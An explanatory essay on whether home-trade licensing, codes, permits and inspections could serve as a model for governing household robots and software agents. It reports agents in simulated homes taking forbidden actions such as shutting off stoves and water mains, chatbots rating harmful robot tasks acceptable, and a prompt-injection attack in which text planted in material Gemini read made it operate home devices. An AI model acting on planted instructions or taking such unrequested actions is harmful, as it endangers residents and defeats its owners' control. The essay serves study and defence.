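# Building codes, permits and inspections as a model for governing AI agents in private homes

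## How home trades are regulated, and which AI agents now work in homes

State and local governments in the United States regulate skilled work in private homes through several institutions that developed separately and now interlock. They license the people who do wiring, plumbing and building, adopt codes for how the work must be done, require certified products, issue permits for individual jobs and inspect the results. Rules on liability, insurance and bonds address the damage that still occurs. Together these make up the trades regime, which exists largely because almost nobody who could judge the work is present when electricians and plumbers do it.

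AI agents have begun to work in the same rooms. Some are household robots, which move and handle things under the control of their own software, a remote operator, or both. Others are software agents, AI programs that operate a home's connected locks, heating and appliances by themselves. No regime comparable to the one for home trades covers either kind. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes a patchwork of consumer-safety, privacy and liability law, most of it older than the machines. In 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, adopted a resolution noting that California has no "comprehensive regulatory framework governing the commercial deployment and operation of humanoid robots", according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Whether the trades regime could fill that gap depends on what its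 parts do, and a single job involves most of them.

### Rewiring a kitchen in California

Suppose the owner of a 1950s house in Oakland wants new kitchen wiring for an induction range and a dishwasher. The owner hires an electrical contractor licensed by the Contractors State License Board, as California requires for all but small jobs. Anyone can look up the contractor's license number on the board's website, and the board can suspend or revoke the license. Licensing controls who may do the work but guarantees little about how well this kitchen will be wired.

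Before opening a wall, the contractor applies to the city for a permit, which is official permission for one job. The application requires an address, a description of the work and a fee. The city then knows about work it would otherwise have no way of noticing, and an inspector will come.

The electrician must follow the building code, a set of legally adopted rules for construction, wiring, plumbing and similar work. For wiring, California adopts an amended version of the National Electrical Code, a model text that the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, revises every three years. Many of its rules are very specific. A kitchen needs at least two 20-ampere circuits for its countertop outlets, and no point along the wall behind the counter may be more than 24 inches from an outlet, so that appliance cords don't have to run past the sink. The outlets also need ground-fault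 protection, a device that compares the current going out with the current coming back and cuts the power when the two differ by about five thousandths of an ampere, because the missing current may be passing through a person. These rules are prescriptive, meaning that they specify the method to use. A performance rule would specify only the result, such as no dangerous shocks, and leave the method open.

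The electrician and the inspector both check circuit breakers for the mark of a recognized laboratory, such as UL, instead of testing the breakers themselves. The mark shows that the product is listed, which means the laboratory has certified that this type of product meets a safety standard. Later checks at the factory look for undisclosed changes by the maker.

Once the cables are in place, and while the wall is still open, the contractor stops work and calls the city for a rough-in inspection. The inspector checks that the electrician has grounded the metal boxes, secured the cables, and put steel plates on the studs wherever a drywall screw could reach a cable. If something is wrong, the inspector writes a correction notice and the wall stays open until the next visit. Finding the same fault a week later would mean tearing out new drywall. Once the outlets and appliances are in, an inspector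 returns for the final inspection, tests the ground-fault outlets, checks the labels in the electrical panel, and closes the permit. The record stays with the address, where a later buyer can find it.

If the kitchen catches fire anyway, the owner can sue the contractor. The contractor's liability insurance, if there is any, pays for injuries and property damage. A surety bond covers a narrower set of problems. It is a bonding company's promise to pay a limited sum if the contractor breaks its obligations, for instance by abandoning a half-finished job. The bonding company then recovers the money from the contractor. California requires every licensed contractor to have a bond.

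None of these parts would do much alone. A licensed electrician can still make mistakes. The inspector spends perhaps half an hour in the house and cannot see inside a breaker. The laboratory tests the breaker but does not know who will install it or how. Insurance and bonds pay only after the harm, although an insurer that expects to pay has reasons to care about the other parts.

Most of what people buy is regulated much less heavily than work on their homes. A customer can soon recognize a bad haircut, but a homeowner looking at a freshly painted wall can't tell whether the wiring behind it is good, and may never find out. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after paying. A loose terminal screw behind an outlet may carry current for years, heating a little whenever somebody boils a kettle, and start a fire after the house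 has been sold and the contractor has retired. In a row house, the fire can spread to neighbors who had no say in the work. Home repairs also lack the informal checks of a factory, where a supervisor or coworker might notice a shortcut. The occupants of a house are often out, and officials generally need consent or a warrant to enter.

How much of this reasoning applies to AI agents depends on what they do in a home and who is controlling them at the time. For household robots, it is harder to tell who is in control than the advertising suggests.

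### Household robots for sale and for hire

In September 2026, households in the United States could order humanoid robots from three makers, 1X, Unitree and Booster Robotics, according to *Year of the Robot* by the lawyers Forrest and Caravello (2026). Only 1X's robot, NEO, comes close to being a general household product. 1X began in Norway and builds NEO in Hayward, California. NEO is 168 centimeters tall and weighs 30 kilograms, about half as much as its competitors, according to a review in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Out of the box, it can open doors, fetch objects, switch on lights and find its way around a home, but it needs further training to do laundry, cleaning and kitchen work.

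Customers booked 10,000 NEO robots, a year's production, within five days of the launch in October 2025, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). The company plans to reach a capacity of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Use is harder to document than demand. At the end of April 2026, the robots coming off the line were going first to 1X's own employees for testing in their homes, and the company promised to begin customer deliveries by the end of the year.

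The R1, from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is the cheapest humanoid on the American market at $4,999, a quarter of NEO's price. The basic model walks around and chats but does few household chores, and the same is true of Booster's K1 Geek, which costs $5,999. A version of the R1 that its owner can train on chores costs $15,950. At the end of July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission moved to ban new imports of foreign-made humanoids on security grounds, as Forrest and Caravello explain, though owners can keep robots already in the country. The ban may make the R1 hard to restock.

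Figure AI, a California company, is further from a sale and has published more about performance. It put its third-generation robot, Figure 03, into homes for early testing in late 2025. On September 17, 2026, it reported results from 30 homes that were new to the robots, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behavior. A trial counted as finished only if the robot completed the whole task. The company was testing its own product, but the scoring rule is strict and unfamiliar homes are the right place for the test. The gain from 9% to 56% is large, though the robots still failed to finish 44% of the trials.

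Probably only a small share of the humanoid robots now in use are in homes. The market analysis firm Counterpoint Research put worldwide shipments at more than 38,000 for the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the latest growth, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub.

When a robot's software can't do a chore, its maker can have a person control the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. The operator watches live video from the robot's cameras and steers its arms and hands from a headset or a control station, while software on the robot handles balance and fine motor control. 1X calls its version Expert Mode. The owner picks a chore and a time in an app, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset connects at that time and does the chore with the robot's hands. A neural network learns from each session. According to Компьютерра,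 the operator can connect only with the owner's permission, and a glowing ring on the robot's head shows when someone is connected. Owners can close off rooms, and 1X can blur people in the video. PC Gamer reported that the company needs data from customers' homes to improve the product, and that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said anyone buying in 2026 was "okay with that social contract".

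In late July 2026, the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics began sending teleoperated humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that customers book visits of one to three hours and usually get two robots, and that the company has since added Los Angeles but still invites customers from a waitlist. The pilot is open to 1,000 households, and each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* describes the fleet as a "handful" of robots on Unitree hardware. The robots vacuum, wipe counters and empty the trash. Tau excludes ladders, outdoor work, biohazards and anything involving medication or cash.

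Each robot has one operator, a background-checked employee at Tau's own facility, who watches its camera feed for the entire visit and decides when to take over. An adult has to stay home throughout. Tau accepts no keys or door codes, and anyone present can stop the visit, according to the company's terms as reported in The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The robot's microphones stay off, so the operator can speak to the people in the room but cannot hear them answer. Tau records video, depth data and every motion command, which make up much of an action log, a time-stamped record of what an agent was told, sensed and did. It keeps the recordings indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, mainly to use them for training. According to the terms, the recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", and the price is consistent with that.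 If $30 covers two robots with an operator each, Tau takes in $15 for an hour of an employee's time, in a city whose minimum wage is above $19.

These products differ in how much of the work people do. At Tau, a person is in charge of all of it, even when software makes some of the movements. For NEO, a product-liability lawyer's article on Mondaq puts the robot's own share at roughly 60 to 70%, with a teleoperator doing the rest. The article gives no source or unit for the figure, which could refer to minutes, chores or movements, so it deserves little weight. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter spent a day with NEO in 2025, a teleoperator carried out every chore, but that was a year ago, before any customer had one. On May 14, 2026, Gatsby, another San Francisco company, completed what Barrientos, in *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*, called the country's first consumer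 home cleaning by a humanoid, for a flat $150. PYMNTS describes that service as running with no live human operator, but Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* raises the question of what Gatsby's remote operator can see. Reporters disagree on whether a person is involved, and a customer watching the robot work would have no better way to tell.

Companies also differ on whether the householder is supposed to supervise. Tau requires an adult in the home. 1X instructs users to "remain attentive during operation", but its launch video showed owners going out and leaving NEO to clean. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* pointed out this mismatch.

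### Software agents

Software agents are far more common than robots and attract less notice. The ones most Americans would recognize are the voice assistants Amazon Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri. In 2025, Amazon rebuilt Alexa around a large language model under the name Alexa+, and Google began replacing the older Google Assistant on household speakers with Gemini for Home. All three assistants can operate locks and thermostats, and Alexa and Google's assistant also work with many connected ovens. Since 2024, Home Assistant, an open-source program for running connected homes, has let owners link a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude to whichever devices they choose.

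A software agent acts in a home by sending commands over the network to devices such as locks and ovens, which carry them out. What the agent may do without asking therefore depends partly on its maker, partly on the device's maker and partly on settings that the household may have accepted in a hurry.

Heating has the fewest barriers to automatic control. Google's Nest thermostats can turn the temperature down when phones and motion sensors suggest that everyone has left. Since 2021, Alexa users have been able to let it act on what Amazon calls hunches, such as an inference that the house is empty, without confirming each time. Alexa will lock a door on request but normally requires a spoken PIN to unlock one, as does Google's assistant with many locks. Some lock makers offer a setting that bypasses the PIN by unlocking the door when the owner's phone comes near. Ovens have the firmest limit.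 On many models, nobody can start the oven remotely until someone has pressed a remote-start button on the appliance, which makes it likely that someone has looked inside that day.

These defaults are sensible and roughly match how bad a mistake would be. Most are also product decisions, which a company can reverse in an update.

The distinction between robots and software agents may not last. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, November 2026) described a NEO head without a body, meant to sit on a mantelpiece and control the home's devices. A full NEO with the same software could turn a lock by sending it a command or by hand.

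### Three jobs

Most of the questions about applying the trades regime to these agents come up in one of three jobs.

In the hired cleaner case, a company sends a robot to a house for two hours. The robot vacuums by itself, and a remote operator on call takes over when it gets stuck. In Tau's present service, every robot still has an operator's full attention. Sharing one operator among several houses would make the business profitable. A human cleaner in California needs no trade license for the same work, so the regime barely applies to this job today.

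Replacing a ceiling light is much closer to a trade. If an owner tells the household's humanoid to replace the light fixture in the hall, the robot has to find the right circuit breaker, confirm that the wires are dead, climb something, hold the new fixture up while joining the conductors, and leave connections that will stay tight for decades, out of sight above the ceiling. No robot now on sale could be trusted with this. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. But such forecasts have been failing lately. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of hard household tests for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to stand for years. Scientific American reported that a San Francisco company's robot was passing them within months. Owners may also give a robot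 this work before it is good at it. If an employee operates the robot remotely for the difficult part, it is unclear who replaced the light: the owner who gave the order, the company that made the robot, or the employee, who may never have wired anything.

In the third job, a software agent manages an empty house without a robot. On a winter weekday, it turns the heating down after the last resident's phone leaves, locks the front door, unlocks it at noon for a dog walker, and turns on the oven at 5:30 p.m. to cook a dish that somebody put in that morning. These actions are ordinary, and products on sale can already do most of them. But the agent knows the house only through its sensors, and nobody is home for about nine hours to notice if they are wrong.

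## How robots and software agents fail in homes, and how that differs from a tradesperson's mistake

The mistakes that researchers have measured in AI agents are mostly wrong readings of a situation, followed within seconds by an action. An agent that detects a smoke alarm, for example, has little information about whether the cause is a fire, an overheating pan, somebody frying onions or a broken sensor, and each needs a different response. An electrician's classic mistake, by contrast, is a bad connection that sits behind a wall for years. Nearly all the measurements of agents come from simulated homes, so they are better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often they will.

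### Wrong choices in simulated homes

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models in a simulated house. Each model controlled a humanoid robot and the connected devices, including the stove, the locks and the water main. The researchers ran 20 tasks twice with each model, for 240 runs in all. Each run began with an alert or a message from a resident, and the model passed only if it reached the right outcome without doing anything forbidden. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks both times and scored 61.9% with five groups of tasks weighted equally. No model passed all four smoke-alarm tasks.

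Of the 122 runs that failed, 42 included a forbidden action and 16 left out a required one. Models shut off the water when somebody had only tipped over a watering can, called emergency services about an overheating pan, and turned off the stove while a resident was cooking. GPT-6 Astra turned off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before looking through any camera, whether the cause was a fire or a resident making dinner. It identified the cook about 15 seconds later. It had time to look first, because in the task with an overheating pan, the oil would not ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm.

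The scoring makes this look worse than it is because, as the researchers acknowledge, an interrupted dinner counts as much as a missed fire. Many householders would accept a few interrupted dinners if the agent never let a pan burn. The models' failures to act are more worrying. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which could run on a computer in the home, took no forbidden actions in the main runs. But across all its runs in that house, it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off a real leak. None of the six models locked the house after a resident had left, although an ordinary automation rule tied to the resident's phone can do that without AI. The models handled alarms better than routine events that called for action.

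Results from one house also carried over poorly to others. When ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma in ten more simulated homes, it passed 42% of the tests, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. In seven of the eight homes where they tried the stove task, it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking, a mistake it had not made in the main runs. A company that tests its robot in one demonstration apartment will therefore learn little about how the robot will behave in customers' homes.

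Software agents without a robot do better, at least with direct commands. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 85% overall and 94% on simple commands. No model scored above 71% on setting up standing rules, such as turning on the staircase lights whenever a sensor detects motion in certain rooms. A wrong rule can do more harm than a wrong command because it runs again every day, and the person who asked for it may be out. Much of what the agent in the empty house does on a winter weekday would come from such rules.

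Older tests looked at whether a robot could finish a chore without creating a hazard. In IS-Bench, a simulated set of 161 household scenarios, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% of them safely, as ElMallah and colleagues recount. In SafeAgentBench, another simulated test, models refused only 5 to 10% of plainly hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). GPT-4o dates from 2024, and those percentages are surely out of date. The gap between finishing a job and finishing it safely may last longer, because customers can see whether the towels are folded but will seldom know how close the robot came to starting a fire while folding them.

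### Instructions that a worker would refuse

A plumber would probably refuse if a customer told him to hide an elderly relative's walking frame. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would reject such tasks. They described a robot with arms and cameras to four chatbots available in December 2023 and had each rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Of 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat rated 10 acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Microsoft's Copilot 1. All four rated it acceptable to take away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission.

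The wording made a large difference. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In a separate part of the study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people a robot should ask to cook dinner. It nearly always chose the person without a disability, even when the disability would not affect cooking.

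The study appeared in a journal in 2025. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) presented it as a test of robots, but no robot took part. The chatbots, which are now three years old, answered each question once, in text. The researchers also applied a very strict standard, borrowed from aircraft testing, that almost any model would fail because a single dangerous answer makes the whole system unsafe. A less publicized result is more useful. About a fifth of the chatbots' decisions were wrong when the researchers asked only how difficult each task was, compared with about an eighth when they also asked whether the task was acceptable. Whether a harmful instruction got through therefore depended partly on whether anything in the system had prompted the chatbot to consider if the task was acceptable.

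A separate safety check can run every time a robot plans an action. RoboGuard, another system that ElMallah and colleagues describe, compares a robot's plan with a set of safety rules before the robot moves. Under deliberate attack, it cut unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests a related idea, a second model that watches a household robot and flags unsafe actions, somewhat like the supervisor that home trades lack. Fixed rules can still fail when sensor readings are ambiguous. For example, a rule that closes the water valve whenever the leak sensor is wet will do so even if the water came from a tipped watering can.

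### Falls, grip and contact

Household wiring can be made safe by switching it off. When a ground-fault outlet detects a fault, it cuts the power, and the worst result is usually a kitchen without power. Switching off a humanoid robot while it is standing on two legs is not safe, because it has to correct its balance continuously and falls if it loses power or control.

The average humanoid robot is 163 centimeters tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), from a study group at the engineering association IEEE. Prather and Keller warn that in a serious failure such a robot can tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. A rough calculation, assuming the center of mass is at half the robot's height, gives about 530 joules for a fall to the floor, as much energy as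 a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from nearly eight meters, though the joints and the floor would absorb part of it. The same calculation gives about 250 joules for 1X's lighter NEO. NEO is also softer on the outside. Prather and Keller name 1X as one of only two makers that do not cover their robots in hard metal, carbon fiber or hard plastic.

Emergency stops are also a problem for walking robots. Pressing one on a factory arm can cut the power, and the brakes then hold the arm in place. Cutting the power to a walking robot could cause the fall that the person pressing the button wanted to prevent. A home humanoid needs a stop that makes it sit or kneel before cutting the power, and this works only if its motors and balancing software are still working.

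Makers say more about what a robot's hands can sense than about how hard they can squeeze. In an article for CLM, an organization for insurance-claims and litigation professionals, the product-liability lawyer Ian Stewart notes that the sensors on the Figure 03 robot detect forces as small as three grams. That sensitivity helps a robot hold an egg, but it does not limit the robot's grip. Factory robots that work close to people must limit their force if they touch someone by accident. Helping an elderly man out of bed requires a firm, deliberate hold, which Prather and Keller say the current standard for those robots does not cover. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* also lists tripping, entanglement and unintended contact as household risks. The report it summarizes finds that standards for industrial and hospital robots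 fit homes badly, because homes contain children, pets and people with no training.

Recorded injuries are few, and the best-known one did not happen in a home. In June 2026, a video from China showed a humanoid robot kicking a small child in the stomach during a public martial-arts show. The child was all right afterwards (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*). Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). If they were right, the robot had no fault to repair. The mistake was letting a child stand within reach of a machine that was correctly carrying out its program, and a family living room has no barrier to keep a child out of reach.

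There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a humanoid robot injuring someone in a private home, and no official count of such injuries. Because so few humanoids are in homes, the absence of cases is weak evidence that they are safe. Stewart, writing in 2026, treats the first serious lawsuit over a home-robot injury as still to come.

### Outsiders who take control

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and falls, and fewer with cybersecurity. Yet a hacker taking control of a robot is the failure that least resembles anything in the trades. A burglar can bribe or impersonate a locksmith, but can't take control of every locksmith at a company overnight, as a hacker might with a company's robots.

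Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the clearest demonstration on a real product, Google's Gemini, in *Invitation Is All You Need!* They planted text in material that the assistant would read for its user, and the text changed what the assistant did. Their 14 scenarios included some in which Gemini operated devices in the home. They used only their own accounts and devices, so the experiment shows that such attacks were possible but not how often anyone has tried them.

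The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical, using a scale that combines the likely damage with the ease of the attack. The details of the demonstration affect that rating, and accounts of them differ. The researchers report that the attack opened windows, which their scale counts as severe because a burglar could climb in. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says in *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025) that the attack raised blinds. Both accounts say it switched on a boiler, which the scale counts as only moderate.

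The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions and improved its detection of planted text for all users. The researchers then judged that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. An earlier precaution also helped to limit the damage. When Google first connected Gemini to home devices in 2024, it prevented the assistant from performing some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras, and warned that the controls were "for convenience only", as Willison (2024), a software developer, noted on his blog. A customer takes the same precaution by giving a tradesperson the key to the basement but not the key to the safe.

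Robots have similar weaknesses. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 4, 2026) describes how a security researcher gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from nearby, and how flaws in Shark robot vacuums could have let strangers control them. Makers have fixed some of these flaws but not all. The article considers the practical risk to most households small for now, which seems fair, since the G1 is mainly a research machine. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, October 2026) reports on a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The test illustrates the possible injury but not how likely an attack on a household would be.

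### Operators who can see inside

Companies that offer teleoperation employ outsiders who have permission to look into customers' homes, and the robot's sensors collect far more than a visiting plumber would remember. In his CLM article, Stewart lists video of every room, voices, a three-dimensional floor plan, daily routines, faces and even the way people walk. He asks whether buyers of NEO get adequate warning that an operator in California can see into the house. The owner has to permit each connection, but guests and children don't get a say.

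The documented abuses so far come from simpler devices. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took pictures inside homes, including one of a woman on a toilet, and contract workers labeling the images for AI training shared some on social media. *MIT Technology Review* uncovered this two years later. The people in the homes had agreed to data collection, but hardly to having the images shared this way. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of female customers in bedrooms and bathrooms. In both cases, the companies had given the workers access to the images, and no hacker was involved.

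Withholding images from the models would protect privacy but reduce safety. ElMallah and colleagues repeated their tests with only a list of detected objects and people's postures. GPT-6 Astra passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and it called emergency services about a resident who was asleep in bed. This mistake is understandable because a posture label can indicate that someone is lying down without showing the bed. The comparison used one run per task, so the exact drop is uncertain.

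### One fault in many homes

The failures described so far could happen in a single house. The largest difference between an agent and a tradesperson appears when many houses use the same software, because one fault can then occur in all of them at once. A simple calculation shows why an average error rate hides this kind of shared failure.

Suppose workers do one job a year in each of 100,000 homes, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error per job. The expected number of serious errors is 100,000 × 0.001, or 100 a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from that average, is √(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 10. The total will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100, a range that fire departments, repair firms and insurers can plan for.

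Now suppose that an agent does the same jobs, and that its software has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that affects every home. The average number of failures is still 100, but either no homes fail or all 100,000 do. The standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 3,160, which is more than 300 times as large as before. An insurer could collect premiums for decades without a claim and then face claims that exceed its assets.

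A fault that hits every home is the easiest to catch, because a test in one home would reveal it. Faults that testing misses tend to appear only with a particular appliance, on a cold night or on a certain date. Suppose instead that one software update in ten carries a fault that causes a failure in 1% of homes. The average is again 100 failures per update, but nine updates out of ten cause none and the tenth causes about 1,000. Even though the fault affects only 1% of homes, the standard deviation is about 300, which is 30 times what it is with independent workers.

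How closely real agents resemble either extreme is an open question, but the *HomeLoop* results offer some evidence. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in both runs of each of the 20 tasks, and Gemma passed one run and failed the other on only one task. Two runs per task are not many, but they suggest that a model facing the same situation again will usually make the same mistake. In the tests in ten other homes, Gemma's results changed with the house. Differences between homes therefore keep some mistakes from repeating, but not all of them, since the stove mistake occurred in seven homes out of eight.

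Tradespeople can also repeat the same fault across many homes. Apprentices can all learn a bad habit from one teacher, and a factory can ship a bad batch of breakers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, builders wired an estimated two million American homes with aluminum instead of copper, and the connections tended to loosen and overheat. But aluminum wiring spread one house at a time over years, so others could learn from fires in the earliest homes, while software can reach every home before anyone discovers the first failure.

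### When an update goes wrong

In December 2015, Nest sent its thermostats a software update with a bug that took about two weeks to appear. In January, the bug drained the batteries of some thermostats, which shut down and left their owners without heat. Nest did not say how many homes lost heating. It soon reported that it had solved the problem for 99.5% of affected customers, but some owners had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it with a USB cable and restart it by hand. An owner who was away from a vacation home could not do this, even if the pipes there were freezing.

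A quick test before release would probably have missed this bug, because it caused no visible problems for about two weeks. Companies now commonly send an update to a small share of devices first and watch for trouble before releasing it to the rest. That would have caught the bug only if they had waited long enough.

In August 2017, LockState, a Colorado maker of connected door locks, sent some of its locks an update meant for a different model. About 500 of them stopped working properly, many on homes rented out through Airbnb. The update also cut the locks off from the company's servers, so LockState could not send a correction. Customers had to mail part of the lock back for repair or wait for a replacement, and they used ordinary keys in the meantime. A humanoid robot or an automated heating system may have no such manual backup unless somebody insists on one.

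When the connection survives, central control is a great advantage because the manufacturer can fix devices remotely. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that a flaw in the Romo, a robot vacuum from the drone maker DJI, exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of homes. DJI fixed it with automatic updates that required nothing from owners. Electricians, by contrast, have to repair aluminum wiring house by house. An electrician who learns that she has been making a certain connection badly for 25 years can improve her next job, but she can't remotely fix the thousand kitchens she has already wired, and she may not remember where they are.

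Shared software can spread a correction as quickly as a fault, but the correction reaches only devices that are still online and whose maker is still in business and still supports them. It also can't undo damage such as a fire. Shared software is therefore safer where mistakes do slow or reversible damage, as with a badly tuned heating schedule, than where the harm is done before anyone can respond.

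Machines can also keep far better records than people do. Few electricians could say how tightly they fastened a particular screw years ago, but a robot can store every movement and camera image, and a software agent can store every sensor reading and command. Because ElMallah and colleagues recorded each run, they could tell that a stove switched off half a second after the alarm, before the model had seen any images. An investigator in a real house would want a similarly detailed action log and the exact version of the software running at the time, which Stewart lists among the evidence that injury cases will need.

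But a log holds only what the agent sensed, so if a smoke detector is faulty, the log can record smoke when there was none. SmartBench, another test that ElMallah and colleagues describe, measured whether language models could tell from household device logs if anything was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, raised a false alarm on 78% of the normal logs. It is an older model, and newer ones may read logs better. Still, someone investigating a heating failure may need a picture of the room or a visit to the house, as well as the log.

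## Licensing: who may do the work

An action log helps an investigator after something has gone wrong. Licensing applies earlier, because the state decides who may do the work and can later withdraw permission. A state could use the same power to decide which machines may work on a home's wiring. But legislators designed trade licenses for people, and much of what makes a license effective depends on the fact that people learn slowly, work in one house at a time and need the income.

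### Earning a license in California

In California, a business can hold a contractor's license, but each license requires a qualifying individual who has the experience and passes the examinations. Counsel Stack's *California § 7025* defines a "person" who can be a contractor to include individuals, partnerships, corporations and other organizations. Employees who work only for wages don't need a contractor's license, according to Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016), though electricians employed by a contractor need a separate state certification.

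The qualifying individual must have worked in the trade for four years at journey level, that is, as a fully trained worker who needs no supervision. The Contractors State License Board's *Step 3* requires someone who saw the work, such as an employer, a fellow worker or a building inspector, to vouch for it. A completed apprenticeship or an engineering degree can replace up to three of the four years. A law degree can replace two, which is reasonable given that the license also covers running a business.

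The board checks some of these claims. The Contractors State License Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) reports that investigators looked into the experience of 212 applicants between January and July 2026. They verified 103 and denied 55, and most of the rest withdrew. The board doesn't look this closely at everyone, so the figures don't show how many applicants exaggerate. Applicants also give fingerprints for a criminal background check, which excludes very few people. In 2025, the board denied five applicants because of the check and gave 179 others a probationary license.

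Candidates then take two written examinations on a computer, one on law and business and one on the trade. The board revises each examination at least every five to seven years, starting from interviews with working contractors about what the job requires. Neither examination includes a practical test, so the evidence that candidates can do the physical work has to come from their years of supervised work.

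A trainee electrician needs 8,000 hours on the job (about four years of full-time work) and 720 hours of instruction before taking the certification exam, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *General electrician*. A certified electrician may supervise only one trainee at a time, and *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 8 § 296.3* requires the supervision to be direct and on site.

A license also covers only certain kinds of work. California divides contractors into dozens of classes, and the 28,389 active licenses in class C-10 permit electrical work but not roofing. Working outside the class is a violation even for a skilled firm. In one recent case, a car dealership in Solano County paid a structural steel contractor $335,655, and the contractor repaired an existing roof, work its license did not cover. The roof leaked badly, and another contractor judged the work worthless.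 The Contractors State License Board scheduled the steel contractor's license for revocation in August 2026.

### Losing a license

California's Contractors State License Board received 11,066 complaints in the first seven months of 2026. Most ended in its mediation centers, often with a repair, a refund or a letter of admonishment that the public can see for up to two years. More serious cases can lead to a citation with a fine. In the worst cases, the board files an accusation, which is a formal case to suspend or revoke the license. In those seven months it filed 125 accusations, revoked 143 licenses and put 46 on probation. Some of the revocations came from older cases, so these figures don't follow the same contractors from complaint to outcome. *2025 CSLB by the Numbers* lists 287,015 licensed contractors in the state, so the board revoked about one license in 2,000.

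Suspension is more common and usually has little to do with workmanship. At the end of July 2026, 4,733 licenses were under suspension because the contractor had no valid workers' compensation coverage on file. The board also suspends contractors who don't pay court judgments, state debts or claims on their bonds. These suspensions help customers and employees, but bad wiring alone won't trigger one.

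The board puts the average time to revoke a license at 833 days, from the start of an investigation to the final decision. Scheduling a hearing takes 294 of those days. The contractor can keep working in people's homes for much of that time.

Licensing alone can't physically prevent unlicensed work, and some contractors keep working after their licenses are suspended or become invalid. In 2019, a roofing contractor whose license had been invalid since 2017 bid on a job in Napa County that was part of a sting operation. His business card still showed the license number. In Los Angeles County, investigators found a painter with a suspended license working under another contractor's number in March 2025, and found him working again two months later, according to the Contractors State License Board. The board's recent study of unlicensed work estimated that more than 70,000 unlicensed contractors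 operate in California, or about one for every four licensed ones.

### Owners who do their own work

California lets some people work on a house without a license. The exemption in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7044* covers owners who improve their own property, if the improvements are not for sale and the owner "personally performs" the work or leaves it to employees paid only wages. A separate paragraph exempts homeowners who have lived in the house for the previous 12 months and limits how often they can use the exemption.

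The exemption removes only the license requirement, so owners must still follow the building code and get permits. An owner who applies for a permit without a contractor signs a declaration. The City of Torrance's *Owner Builder Declaration* includes an option stating that "I, as owner of the property, or my employees" will do the work. The rule is tolerable partly because few people want to rewire their own kitchens, and those who do usually live in the house afterward and bear the risk of their own mistakes.

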